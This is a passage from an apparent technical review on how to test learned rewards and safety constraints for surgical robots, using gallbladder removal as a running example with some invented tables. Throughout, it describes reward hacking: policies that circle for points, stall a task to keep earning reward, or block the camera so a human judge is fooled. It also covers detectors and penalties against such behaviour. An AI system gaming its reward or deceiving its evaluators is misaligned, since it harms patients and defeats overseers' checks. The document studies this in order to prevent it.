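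Because the choice of test cases matters so much, recordings of failures are more useful than further recordings of success. Few recordings of surgical failures exist, but general robotics now has large collections of failures. *RoboFailAtlas* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) collects 124,354 simulated attempts at 85 household and workshop tasks, and 69% of the attempts failed. The paper tests published reward models on 2,951 held-out attempts, measuring the probability that a model scores a successful attempt higher than a failed one. Guessing would give 0.50.

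Models from other groups scored between 0.52 and 0.75. The team's own model reached 0.99, but the team had trained it on other attempts at the same 50 tasks. This suggests that a reward model recognises failures well when it was trained on similar ones and otherwise does little better than chance. A surgical team that uses an off-the-shelf, general-purpose reward model should expect the lower scores until it has tested the model on surgical failures.

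Testing whether a model can tell success from failure is also too coarse for surgery. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (Qin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied recordings in which a physical robot made a mistake and then corrected it, on tasks such as stacking blocks and folding a towel. One existing model separated successful from failed recordings perfectly, yet it scored the moments before a mistake above the mistake itself only 30% of the time. Another, which scored 0.96 for separating success from failure, did so only 9% of the time. These models learn mainly that tasks progress as time passes, so their scores keep rising through the mistake. They would also score a hook touching the bile duct for a second during an otherwise smooth gallbladder removal as progress.

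Qin and colleagues trained their own model on recordings in which people had marked the start of each correction. The model scored the earlier moments higher 74% of the time. The method depends on the operator noticing the mistake and correcting it, so the model cannot learn from a burn that nobody notices.

Zhao and colleagues then trained policies with two of their reward models, and the one that estimated progress less accurately on recorded data produced the better policies. The more accurate model had an error of 0.086, and its policies succeeded 40.0% of the time, hardly better than the 38.0% they started from. The other had an error of 0.096 but also subtracted points for the failures it recognised, and its policies succeeded 50.6% of the time.

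## Training robots against the reward to expose its errors

A tester can look for high-scoring behaviour that recordings of surgeons lack by training policies on the learned reward in a simulator and measuring how much harm those policies do. Researchers use the term "reward hacking" when training finds behaviour that scores well on the reward but badly on the true objective.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells a well-known case from a boat-racing game. The developers used the game's score as the reward and assumed that a high score meant a good race. The policy learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire and crashed into other boats, yet it scored about 20% more than human players. The reward looked sensible on its own, and its fault only appeared on a course where targets come back, so a tester has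 to run the training rather than rely on reading the reward.

### Choosing the harm measures

The tester first lists the injuries the robot could cause and picks a measure for each. For the gallbladder robot, the list might look like this.

| Possible injury | Harm measure | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Burn to the liver or bile duct | Heat dose in the tissue | Damage from a blocked blood supply |
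| Torn vessel or gallbladder | Peak force | Slow tearing under a small, steady pull |
| Hole in the gallbladder or gut | Perforation, yes or no | A thinned wall that gives way days later |
| Cutting in the wrong layer | Ratings by surgeons who don't know which policy they are watching | Anything the camera does not show |

Researchers often express heat dose as equivalent minutes at 43 °C. For temperatures above 43 °C, the formula is

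$$\mathrm{CEM}_{43}=\sum_i 2^{\,T_i-43}\,\Delta t_i,$$

where $T_i$ is the temperature during a short interval and $\Delta t_i$ is its length in minutes. Every extra degree halves the time needed to do the same damage. Ten seconds at 50 °C amount to about 21 equivalent minutes, and ten seconds at 55 °C to about 680. The formula comes from studies of mild heating, so it suits tissue a few millimetres from the hook better than tissue touching it.

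A harm measure has to stay out of the reward to remain an independent check. *Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Two Device Navigation of Cerebral Vessels* (2025) compares six rewards for policies that steer wires through the brain's blood vessels to reach a clot. Three of the rewards penalize force at the tip of the inner wire. The people who demonstrated the task never exceeded 0.80 newtons, so the penalty started at 0.85. That threshold reflects the force careful operators use and may be far from the force that tears a vessel. The team also adjusted the reward's weights based on success, time and tip force, so a low tip force is weak evidence of safety. A policy could keep tip force low while pressing the side of the wire against the vessel. A tester would want a measure that nobody used for tuning, such as force along the whole wire.

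Surgeons' ratings need similar care because raters who see only the camera view used for the training comparisons will probably approve of the same mistakes.

### Running the test

With the measures chosen, the test has five steps:

1. Freeze the learned reward and confirm that the simulator can compute every harm measure.
2. Train several policies on the reward, from weak to strong, and repeat each run with different random seeds.
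3. Run all the policies on the same simulated patients, recording reward and harm separately.
4. Plot harm against reward.
5. Watch the runs of every policy whose reward and harm both went up, and find the behaviour responsible.

A tester can make a policy stronger by using a larger neural network, allowing more attempts, permitting finer movements or switching to a better training method. Training some policies with the learned constraint switched off also helps, since the constraint may be hiding a fault in the reward.

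These invented results show what the gallbladder test could produce. As before, the learned reward $x$ is the share of the attached area cleared, $h$ is the heat dose on a scale from 0 to 1, and the true score is $x-2h$.

| Training attempts | Learned reward $x$ | Heat $h$ | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.37 |
| 100,000 | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.58 |
| 1 million | 0.88 | 0.09 | 0.70 |
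| 10 million | 0.97 | 0.55 | −0.13 |
| 100 million | 1.00 | 0.80 | −0.60 |

Heat rises in every row. Up to a million attempts, this increase is expected because clearing more tissue takes more heat, and the heat per unit of cleared area stays near 0.1. At ten million attempts, the heat per unit of cleared area jumps to almost 0.6 because the policy has learned to linger to clear the last few strands. A tester who stopped at a million attempts would have approved the reward, since the true score had improved at every step.

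A suspicious behaviour may come from a fault in the simulator. *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing* (2023), a case study with a mobile robot, gives two causes of reward hacking in simulation: simplifications or bugs in the simulator, and a reward that differs from what its designer meant. The two need different repairs. If the robot's hook clears tissue by passing through the liver, the engineers must fix the simulator and repeat the test, because the bug has kept training from finding other exploits. To help separate the two causes, they can repeat the suspicious movement with a short hand-coded program, a check that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists for suspected simulator bugs.

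### Sudden changes in stronger policies

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested how reward hacking depends on a policy's strength. They trained policies on a flawed proxy reward in simulations of road traffic, a COVID-19 epidemic and insulin dosing, and in the Atari game Riverraid, then measured a separate true reward. They varied network size, training time, the fineness of the movements and observation noise. Stronger policies often earned more proxy reward and less true reward.

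Some of these changes were abrupt. In one traffic task, a few self-driving cars joined human drivers on a motorway, and the proxy reward was based on average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge smoothly, but networks above a certain size learned to stop their cars on the slip road, which blocked everyone behind them and let the motorway traffic flow freely. This raised the average speed but also the average journey time. Extrapolating from the smaller networks would not have predicted this behaviour.

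The insulin experiment shows that what counts as harm in this test depends on which measure the tester chooses as the true reward. The proxy was a medical score for the risk of dangerously low blood sugar, and the true reward was the cost to a patient with little money, at $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin. Larger networks lowered the medical risk but used so much insulin that treatment cost more. Many doctors would call that trade-off an improvement.

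Pan and colleagues also found that a weak correlation between the proxy and true rewards mostly could not have warned of reward hacking. Over 30 runs per policy, the two rewards were positively correlated in three of the four settings they examined, but reward hacking still occurred.

They then tried to detect bad policies without using the true reward. Each detector compared an unknown policy's choice of movements with that of a trusted policy, which people had judged acceptable. The benchmark had 74 policies, 38 of them labelled problematic. The score was the probability that a detector would rate a problematic policy as more unusual than an acceptable one, so guessing would give 50%. A detector that averaged the difference over a run scored 89% on one traffic task but 45% on the epidemic task. Another, which used the range of the difference during a run, scored 88% on the epidemic task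 but 57% on a different traffic task. Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task, and a tester who lacks the true reward cannot know which one to trust.

### A definition based on a trusted policy

Later work used the trusted policy to define reward hacking itself. An earlier definition, from *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), asks whether raising the proxy can ever lower the true reward. It is so strict that hardly any useful proxy passes. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start instead from a base policy, which can be a person or an existing program. A reward counts as a proxy if its correlation $r$ with the true reward is above zero in the situations the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy $\pi$ trained on the proxy has a lower true reward than the base policy:

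$$J_R(\pi)<J_R(\pi_{\text{base}}).$$

In the gallbladder example, the base policy is the surgeons in the recordings, whose average true score is 0.4. The learned reward has a 0.98 correlation with the true reward. The policy with a million attempts scores 0.70 and is not hacking the reward, but the policy with ten million scores −0.13 and is hacking it. Because the definition compares averages, it can miss a rare disaster, so a surgical test also needs a limit on the harm in the worst runs.

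Laidlaw and colleagues repeated the insulin experiment with the roles of the two rewards reversed. Their proxy emphasized saving money on insulin, and the true reward measured the patient's health. The patients came from an FDA-approved simulator of type 1 diabetes. Training on the proxy alone gave a true reward about eight times as bad as the base policy's.

| Training method | Traffic (thousands) | Epidemic | Insulin (thousands) |
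|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Base policy, no further training | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy, with a penalty for unusual movements | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 |
| Proxy, with a penalty for unusual situations and movements | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

The numbers are true rewards, so values closer to zero are better. The penalties make up the remedy that Laidlaw and colleagues propose.

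### Staying close to the trusted policy

The remedy subtracts a penalty from the proxy when the new policy spends its time differently from the base policy. Let $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ be the share of time that policy $\pi$ spends in situation $s$ making movement $a$, with later steps counting for less. Training maximises

$$J_{\tilde R}(\pi)-\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\text{base}})},\qquad \chi^2=\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\!\left[\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\text{base}}(s,a)}-1\right],$$

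where $\tilde R$ is the proxy. The theory suggests $\lambda=\sigma_{\tilde R}\sqrt{1-r^2}$, where $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ is the spread of the proxy under the base policy. A better proxy therefore needs a smaller penalty. In practice nobody can calculate $\chi^2$ directly for a complex task, so a second network learns to tell the two policies' behaviour apart, and its output gives an estimate.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the true reward improves by at least

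$$\frac{\sigma_R}{r}\left(\frac{J_{\tilde R}(\pi)-J_{\tilde R}(\pi_{\text{base}})}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

Suppose a gallbladder policy always clears between 80% and 100% of the area, with the same range of heat as the surgeons. Only a fifth of the recordings reach that level, so the ratio inside $\chi^2$ is 5 and $\chi^2$ is 4. The formula guarantees an improvement of at least 0.30, and the actual improvement is 0.40. For the policy with a heat dose of 0.8, which no surgeon used, $\chi^2$ is infinite, so the formula guarantees nothing, but the infinite penalty would have stopped training from choosing that policy. The guarantee only keeps a policy from performing worse than the surgeons, so it is compatible with the error-regret mismatch, which concerns the distance from the best possible policy.

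The penalty needs to cover situations as well as movements. In the insulin simulator, a policy could give slightly less insulin than the base policy at every step. Each reduction looks harmless, but together they could push blood sugar far outside the healthy range. Penalising only unusual doses did not improve on the base policy there. A hook that stays on a little longer at every touch is a similar case. Pan and colleagues' detectors compared only movements, which may be why they did so poorly on some tasks.

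This approach can even prevent a harm that nobody measures. If the description of the situation includes how long the current has been on, lingering incurs a penalty because it is unusual, even if the simulator doesn't compute heat. But the results in the table use the best penalty strength for each setting, and choosing it requires the true reward. The formula for $\lambda$ needs $r$, which the developers can only estimate with a harm measure. The penalty also hides the fault in the reward without repairing it, so a tester should still train some policies without the penalty. Otherwise the fault may reappear when someone relaxes the penalty to improve performance.

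### Reward hacking in surgical simulators

*LapGym* (Scheikl, Gyenes and colleagues, 2023), a collection of 12 simulated tasks for keyhole surgery, provides two documented surgical cases. In one task, the robot has to pass a loop of thread over a tube and pull it tight around a mark. To help the policy learn, the reward gave points at every step for overlap between the loop and the mark. When these points were too large, the policy held the loop over the mark and never tightened it, because finishing the task would have stopped the points. For example, at 0.1 points per step with 400 steps left, waiting earns 40 points, while finishing earns a bonus of 10.

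In the other case, the simulator in early experiments ended an attempt as soon as the policy broke a safety limit, and training failed more often. Scheikl and colleagues suspect this rule made reward hacking easier. If the policy loses 1 point for every step and 20 for breaking the limit, a policy facing 100 more steps loses fewer points by breaking it at once. They changed most of the tasks so that only success ends an attempt early.

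Both rewards were handwritten. Shahid and colleagues also list reward hacking among the failure modes of surgical robots, and give the example of a tool that vibrates to shorten its measured path. Comparable reports are hard to find for ORBIT-Surgical or for SurRoL, a simulator with mostly rigid objects such as needles and pegs, and even harder to find for learned surgical rewards. The lack of reports is only weak evidence that the rewards are sound, because studies usually report success rates and rarely measure harm separately. For example, in *Simulation of Surgical Suturing Using Position-Based Dynamics and the Material Point Method*, Mussin, Ou and Tavakoli (2026) trained policies to push a needle through simulated soft tissue, and report success rates of 80% for insertion and 68% for extraction. Their reward subtracts points when the needle slides inside the tissue, but it has no term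 for the force on the tissue.

Many of these policies may also be too weak to expose an error. Scheikl and colleagues trained theirs with one standard method for at most ten million steps or 48 hours. One task models part of gallbladder removal, in which the policy has to grasp the organ, lift it and touch a marked point with the hook. Policies given exact positions completed the whole sequence about 40% of the time, and policies given camera images could not learn it. In the loop task, the simulation was so slow that training lasted fewer than a million steps. Soft tissue and complicated contact take the most computing time, so the tasks that most resemble surgery tend to get the least training. A reward that passes such a test may fail once someone has a faster simulator or a better training method. Testers should therefore report how strong their policies were, keep training after the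 success rate levels off, and repeat the test whenever the developers improve the training.

More training cannot reveal a harm that the simulator leaves out. The electric hook in *LapGym* deletes the pieces of tissue it touches. In the simulation that Karimi and colleagues used, reaching the attachment point was enough to remove the tissue. *ORBIT-Surgical* (2024) left the cutting of soft material for future work. If a simulator does not compute heat, a tester can partly compensate by logging the hook's position and the time the current is on, then using the log in a separate calculation of heat flow. Even counting the seconds that an active hook spends near each patch of tissue would make the lingering policy stand out.

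### Judges that a policy can fool

When a person or a vision model supplies the reward, a policy can also learn behavior that only looks successful. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment in which people watched clips of a simulated robot hand and chose those in which it seemed closer to grasping an object. The policy learned to put the hand between the camera and the object, so that the hand only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers solved the problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

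A second camera can also guard against reward errors. In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) had AI coding agents write the reward functions for physical robots doing jobs such as inserting pins and fastening zip ties. The agents used a few minutes of recorded successes and failures to write programs that tell the two apart, and the programs' accuracy was measured on held-out recordings. The zip-tie program checks from two camera views that the strap passes through the head, because a strap beside the head can look fastened from a single view. The pin program combines the camera image with the height of the gripper and an estimate of force. The agents that later trained the policies could not change the finished reward.

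*ENPIRE* reports success rates of up to 99%, but it counts an attempt as a success if the robot manages the task within eight retries. Seven failed tries do little damage when the robot is handling a pin, but could be catastrophic on a bile duct. Extra cameras also would not reveal a deep burn.

*Phase-and-First-Arrival VLM Feedback for Sparse-Reward Reinforcement Learning in Surgical Manipulation*, from September 2026, limits the effect of a vision-language model's errors on training. The model reviews each recorded attempt once, before the policy starts learning. It reports the furthest stage the robot reached, such as grasping or lifting, the time the robot first reached it, and a confidence score. A fixed program discards reports with a confidence below 0.70, no progress or no clear time. It converts each remaining report into a reward, from 0.20 for a grasp to 0.90 for full success,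 and places it within ten steps of the reported time. The policy then learns from a mixture of these recordings and its own new attempts. The new attempts earn reward only by passing the simulator's test of success, so the policy cannot gain reward by finding new ways to exploit the model's errors.

The precaution was needed because the judge was often wrong. Depending on the task, it identified the exact stage in 33–58% of recordings and was within one stage in 73–91%. The confidence threshold did little to catch these errors, since 88–97% of the records passed all the checks. The policies still succeeded in 75.2% of attempts on average in the main comparison, against 52.1% with rewards from an older image-and-text model and 12.3% with the success test alone. With perfect stage labels, they succeeded in 88.6%. A separate, longer experiment compared these records with a single overall score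 from the same model.

| Simulated task | Success with one overall score | Success with stage and time |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up a block | 90.0% | 93.8% |
| Picking up a needle | 82.0% | 85.4% |
| Moving a peg between instruments | 68.0% | 73.4% |
| Inserting a shunt (a small tube) | 58.0% | 78.0% |
| Pulling gauze | 86.0% | 90.6% |

On a physical robot, the policy picked up a block in 18 of 20 trials. None of these tasks involved cutting, and none of the results measured harm. If the success test does not measure the force on the tissue, a policy can still pass by pulling too hard, however carefully the developers limit the judge.

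Another way to limit the judge is to separate progress from risk. In *FIERCE*, Tan, Tu and colleagues (2026) point out that pushing a misaligned connector towards its socket looks like progress but makes a jam more likely. Their reward, designed for general robot tasks, combines a progress term, a penalty for the predicted risk of failure, and a final term based on an independent check of the outcome. The progress term rewards changes in progress, so a robot that holds still near the goal gets nothing from it, unlike the policy with the loop of thread. The risk estimate is imperfect. On unfamiliar tasks, it ranked a failed attempt as riskier than a successful one 82% of the time when given the whole recording, and 69% at the halfway point.

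### Disagreement among several reward models

Developers can also fit several reward models to the same comparisons and distrust behaviour on which they disagree. Training then maximises the average score minus a multiple of the spread:

$$\bar R-k\,\sigma.$$

Suppose five models of the gallbladder task receive the heat dose as an input, but the surgeons who made the comparisons could not see it. Their comparisons then contain almost no information about how to weigh heat, so the models get different weights by chance, such as −0.4, −0.2, 0, 0.2 and 0.4. The careful policy ($x=0.9$, $h=0.1$) has an average score of 0.90 and a spread of 0.03. The hot policy ($x=1.0$, $h=0.8$) has an average of 1.00 and a spread of 0.23. With $k=1$, subtracting the spread from the average gives the careful policy 0.87 and the hot policy 0.77. The careful policy therefore ranks higher, although none of the five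 models has the right weight.

If the models receive only video, they all lack the same information, so the spread is zero and training picks the hot policy.

A spurious cue causes the same problem. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a flawed reward as

$$r=\alpha q+(1-\alpha)s,$$

where $q$ is how acceptable a result really is, $s$ is the spurious cue, and $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. It includes an example in which training on such a reward produces fewer acceptable results, even though the reward had looked accurate on the training data. In the gallbladder comparisons, $s$ could be the dryness of the liver's surface, which every model fitted to them would learn to favour.

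A larger reward model does not reliably prevent exploitation. In an experiment with language models, Laidlaw and colleagues used a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. They did not train a policy on the large model for comparison, because they found that enough training could exploit it too. For the gallbladder robot, reward models would disagree usefully about heat only if at least one were fitted to different evidence, such as sensor readings from bench tissue.

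## Checking learned constraints

The gallbladder robot's developers took its 3-millimetre limit directly from the surgeons' closest approach to the bile duct. Most research methods also take into account what the surgeon could have gained by going closer.

### Inferring a limit from what surgeons pass up

If a surgeon works around the duct although a straight cut would have been faster, there was probably a reason for the detour. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning turns this idea into a procedure. It assumes that each demonstrator solved the problem

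$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad c(s_t,a_t)\le 0\ \text{ at every step},$$

where the reward $r$ is known and $c$ is an unknown function that is positive wherever a movement is forbidden. The program has to recover $c$.

A common version, which *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) adopts, goes back and forth between a policy and a constraint. The program trains a policy $\hat\pi$ to earn as much reward as the current constraint allows. Then it searches a set $\mathcal{C}$ of candidate constraints for the one that best separates this policy from the demonstrator $\pi_E$:

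$$\hat c=\arg\max_{c\in\mathcal{C}}\ J(\hat\pi,c)-J(\pi_E,c).$$

Here $J(\pi,c)$ is the expected total of $c$ over an operation. Ideally, the cycle ends when no candidate has a higher total for the policy than for the surgeons.

Suppose an unconstrained gallbladder policy spends 6 seconds within 3 millimetres of the duct, where surgeons spend 0, and 20 seconds touching the liver, where surgeons spend 19. If these two times are the candidate constraints, the program picks time near the duct because the difference is larger, at 6 seconds compared with 1. It could just as easily pick a harmless habit. If surgeons always hold the hook at one angle for comfort and the policy does not, the program can learn that angle as a constraint.

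Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, prove that a demonstration can reveal which alternatives break a limit if it earns the most reward possible within the true limits. An alternative consists of other movements from the same starting point, followed by the best permitted continuation. If it earns more total reward than the demonstration, it must break a limit, because otherwise the demonstration would not have been the best.

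Their method uses this result to make up for the lack of recorded violations. It varies the recorded movements slightly and predicts the outcomes with a learned model of how the robot moves, so nobody has to perform a dangerous movement. It then treats variants that score higher than the original movement as examples of forbidden behaviour. But surgeons are not perfect, and if a variant scores higher because it is a better way to do the task, the method will count it as forbidden too.

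### How an error in the reward becomes an error in the constraint

The inference depends on knowing what the demonstrators were trying to achieve. Suppose surgeons near the duct always set the hook to 30 watts. Let $p$ be the power in tens of watts, and let the assumed reward be

$$r(p)=p-\tfrac{k}{2}p^2.$$

The first term represents faster cutting and the second the nuisance of smoke. Without a limit, the best power is $1/k$. At the observed setting, $p=3$, the slope of the reward is $1-3k$. A positive slope means more power would have earned more reward, so the program infers that a limit kept the surgeons from using more.

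With $k=0.2$, the slope is 0.4 and the best power without a limit would have been 50 watts, so the program infers a limit of 30 watts. With $k=1/3$, the same recordings give a slope of zero. Surgeons would have chosen 30 watts even without a limit, so the program infers none.

If the true value is 0.2 but developers assume 1/3, they miss a real limit, and a robot trained on a reward that favours a dry surface may use 50 watts beside the duct. If they make the opposite mistake, they infer a limit that doesn't exist, which could keep the robot from stopping a bleed.

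Surgeons also differ in their preferences. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) criticises earlier methods for assuming that all demonstrations come from one type of expert whose reward is fully known. Its method sorts the demonstrations into groups, fits a separate reward to each group, and infers one set of constraints for all groups. This should help when some surgeons prefer speed and others prefer a clear view. But if all the surgeons dislike smoke, the method can still wrongly infer a constraint from that shared preference.

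### Limits that leave no trace

Safe demonstrations contain no violations, so they fit many possible limits equally well, as they do many rewards. If surgeons never came within 3 millimetres of the duct, the recordings are consistent with a minimum distance of 1, 2 or 3 millimetres. The reward narrows the choice only where surgeons had something to gain by crossing the limit. If they had no reason to enter an area, the recordings look the same whether it is forbidden or harmless.

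Suppose the developers define the forbidden region relative to landmarks such as the edge of the liver. In all the recorded patients, the duct was in its usual place, and no hook entered an area high behind the gallbladder. In a new patient, a bile duct runs through that area. The demonstrations contain no evidence about the area, so the constraint there depends on the developers' default. If they permit unvisited areas, the robot may burn the duct. Forbidding unvisited areas protects the duct but also stops the robot in many places where it could have worked without harm. Requiring a minimum distance from the duct avoids this problem only if the robot recognises the unusual structure as a duct.

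Collections of recordings often leave out the patients whose operations could fill this gap. *Impact of AI system on recognition for anatomical landmarks* describes a system trained on 95 of 230 gallbladder operations at a Japanese hospital. The team excluded patients with severe inflammation or abnormal bile ducts because the landmarks were difficult to mark. *ImitateCholec* likewise excludes pig organs with abnormal anatomy.

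### Permitting harm and forbidding what is needed

A learned constraint can permit something harmful or forbid something the surgeon needs to do. Both errors appear in Zhang and colleagues' results for one task, in which a simulated four-legged robot had to stay above position −3. Their method for learning limits of a known form put the boundary at −2.05, so it excluded some safe positions. ICSDICE, an older method, put it at −3.99 and so allowed some forbidden positions. The errors are almost the same size, 0.95 and 0.99, but only the second would let the robot do damage.

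A tester should therefore report two rates:

$$\text{missed harm}=\frac{\text{harmful situations permitted}}{\text{all harmful situations}},\qquad \text{needless prohibition}=\frac{\text{harmless situations forbidden}}{\text{all harmless situations}}.$$

Suppose a tester tests two constraints on 1,000 combinations of hook position, power and duration near the duct, and 200 of those combinations produce a harmful heat dose.

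| Constraint | Harmful and permitted | Harmless but forbidden | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 of 200 (20%) | 120 of 800 (15%) | 84% |
| B | 0 of 200 (0%) | 160 of 800 (20%) | 84% |

Accuracy does not distinguish between them, although A would let the robot burn the duct and B would not.

Testers can use held-out safe demonstrations to check whether a learned constraint forbids safe movements. They replay the demonstrations and count how often the constraint would have blocked the surgeon, giving extra weight to movements the patient needed, such as those that stop a bleed. This test cannot detect whether a constraint allows unsafe movements, because even a constraint that forbids nothing would pass.

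Measuring missed harm requires harmful situations, which nobody may create in patients. The tester can instead use bench tissue with temperature sensors, or a separate heat calculation. The most informative tests hold the hook at the edge of the permitted region, at the highest permitted power and for the longest permitted time. In the gallbladder example, holding the hook at 3.1 millimetres for ten seconds would reveal that the constraint doesn't limit duration.

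In simulated tasks, researchers know the true limits, so they can measure both errors directly. Zhang and colleagues tested their method for learning limits of unknown shape on four simulated mazes. They measured overlap as the area shared by the true and recovered forbidden regions, divided by the area that either covers. Their method's overlap averaged 0.71, against 0.43 for ICSDICE, even though ICSDICE also received recordings that could include violations. For every method, the test marked the highest-scoring 15% of the maze as forbidden, so it measures whether a method found the right places but not whether it would have chosen the right size of region.

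A program then planned routes around each recovered region. Routes based on the new method broke the true limit in 4–9% of time steps, compared with 14–21% for ICSDICE. Even routes planned with the true map broke it in 0–6% of time steps, because the simulated robot sometimes cut across corners. The new method is a clear improvement, but a hot hook that spends 4% of its time in a forbidden region could still destroy a duct.

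### Accepting only mixtures of safe behaviour

A more cautious approach avoids guessing where the limit is. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, accept a new policy only if its average behaviour is a mixture of behaviour already known to be safe. They describe each policy by its features, which are measured quantities such as heat and force, added up over an operation and averaged over many operations. Let $\pi_1$ to $\pi_k$ be the safe demonstrators and $\mathbf f$ the features. The method accepts a policy $\pi$ if there are weights $w_1$ to $w_k$, none of them negative and together adding up to 1, for which

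$$\mathbf f(\pi)=w_1\,\mathbf f(\pi_1)+\dots+w_k\,\mathbf f(\pi_k).$$

The set of all such mixtures is the convex hull of the demonstrations. For two features, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points.

Suppose three surgeons have average (heat, force) values of (1,1), (3,1) and (1,3), so the hull is a triangle. A policy at (1.5,2) is accepted, because

$$(1.5,\,2)=0.25\,(1,1)+0.25\,(3,1)+0.5\,(1,3).$$

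A policy at (2.5,2.5) would need weights of −0.5, 0.75 and 0.75. A negative weight is not allowed, so the method rejects it.

The proof of safety takes one line. The method assumes that every true limit is a weighted sum of the features that must not exceed some threshold $\xi$, or $\phi\cdot\mathbf f(\pi)\le\xi$. If all the demonstrators satisfy this, then so does any mixture of them:

$$\phi\cdot\mathbf f(\pi)=\sum_i w_i\,\phi\cdot\mathbf f(\pi_i)\le\sum_i w_i\,\xi=\xi.$$

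The proof does not require knowing the surgeons' rewards, or that they operated optimally.

No method can safely accept policies outside the hull without further assumptions. The three surgeons' policies fit a rule that heat plus force must not exceed 4, which forbids (2.5,2.5), but they fit equally well with separate limits of 3 on heat and 3 on force, which permit it. The hull also excludes a policy at (0.5,0.5), which is gentler than any of the surgeons' policies, because the method has no information that less heat and force are safer, and too little force might let the tissue slip.

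The guarantee applies to averages across patients, not to each patient. A policy that gives 99 patients a heat value of 1.4 and the hundredth a value of 11.4 averages 1.5, and the method accepts it if its average force is 2. To protect each patient, a tester has to add a limit on the worst case, because the hull does not supply one.

The demonstrations must also be safe. Suppose a fourth surgeon, at (4,4), seemed to do well but had patients who returned with bile leaks. Adding this surgeon brings (2.5,2.5) into the hull, since it is halfway between (1,1) and (4,4). The tester also has to estimate the averages from recordings. With two features, two true limits, three surgeons and a discount factor of 0.99, about 480 recordings from each surgeon would keep any excess below 1% of the largest possible total with 95% confidence, according to Lindner and colleagues' formula.

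They also show that developers cannot always replace a constraint with a learned reward. Suppose a limit allows a risky shortcut in at most half of operations on average, and the best policy uses it exactly that often. For this mixture to be optimal under a reward, the reward must give the same value to the shortcut and the safe route. A policy that always takes the shortcut would then also be optimal under that reward, even though it breaks the limit.

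Hulls become impractical when the robot works from camera images, which contain far too many numbers. *LS3* (Wilcox, Balakrishna et al., 2021) compresses each image to 32 numbers and trains a classifier to recognise situations from which the robot has previously completed its task. The robot may explore, but its plans must end in such a situation. A second classifier helps the robot avoid obstacles but, unlike the first, needs recordings of violations. The method worked on a physical cable-routing task. In surgery, it would also miss delayed harm, because an operation that ends with a dying duct counts as a completed task.

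### Proving that a policy obeys a rule

Once developers have a constraint, they need to check whether the policy satisfies it. Simulated runs cover only the situations that arise in them, whereas formal verification proves mathematically what a neural network will do over a whole range of inputs.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Formal Verification for Tissue Retraction* (Pore, Corsi and colleagues, 2021) applied formal verification to a simulated kidney operation. The robot had to approach a tumour, grasp the fat covering it and lift the fat away. The network received eight numbers, including the position of the instrument tip and its distance from the target, and moved the tip in steps of half a millimetre. One policy lost points during training for leaving a safe workspace or touching an organ, while another was trained without this penalty.

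The team wrote 11 properties, each for one side of the workspace during either the approach or the lift. A property has the form "if the inputs are within these ranges, the network does not choose this movement". To check one, a program passes the ranges through the network layer by layer and calculates bounds on the score of each movement. If the score for moving outwards is between 0.1 and 0.4, and the score for staying still is between 0.5 and 0.9, the network never chooses to move outwards for any input within the ranges. If the bounds overlap, the program splits the input ranges into smaller pieces and tries again, until it can prove or disprove the property on each piece.

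The violation rate is the share of the input range in which the network breaks the property.

| Property | Trained with penalty | Trained without penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Limit towards the spine, approach | 24.4% | 91.4% |
| Lower limit on the third axis, approach | 9.4% | 61.5% |
| Average of all 11 properties | 3.07% | 27.02% |

The penalised policy violated none of the other nine properties. For those, the analysis covers every input in the specified ranges, which no number of simulated runs could do. For the two in the table, it located the inputs that lead to violations. The safety penalty had almost no effect on how much of the tumour the robot exposed. It was also important to test all the properties together, because a policy trained with only the first few never violated them but violated another across that property's entire range.

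Pore and colleagues describe the violation rate as an upper bound on the probability of breaking a property, but this holds only if the robot encounters the inputs that break it no more often than their share of the input range. In 1,000 simulated runs, the penalised policy rarely encountered these inputs, but an error in the measured position could produce one.

A proof shows only that the network obeys a written property, and the property itself may be wrong. These properties restricted the position of the instrument tip, so they did not cover the force on the tissue. The team took organ positions from scans made before the operation, so the proof does not cover organs that have since moved. For the gallbladder robot, developers could prove that the policy never moves the hook closer once it is within 3.5 millimetres of the duct. A policy that holds the hot hook still at 3.1 millimetres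 would satisfy that property and still burn the duct. Verification is also much harder for a policy that works from camera images, because the analysis must cover a huge number of inputs instead of eight.

### Maps of safe and dangerous zones

Many surgical constraints depend on recognising anatomy. A rule to stay away from a duct does not protect it if the robot is wrong about where the duct is. Some researchers have therefore trained networks to mark on the video where it is safe to cut.

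The best-known example is GoNoGoNet, which divides the image during gallbladder removal into zones. *Systematic review on the use of artificial intelligence to identify anatomical structures* (Corallino, Balla and colleagues, 2025) defines the Go zone as the area close to the lower edge of the gallbladder, where cutting is unlikely to cause a major bile duct injury. The No-Go zone is deeper and includes the structures at the entrance to the liver. Unmarked areas are in between.

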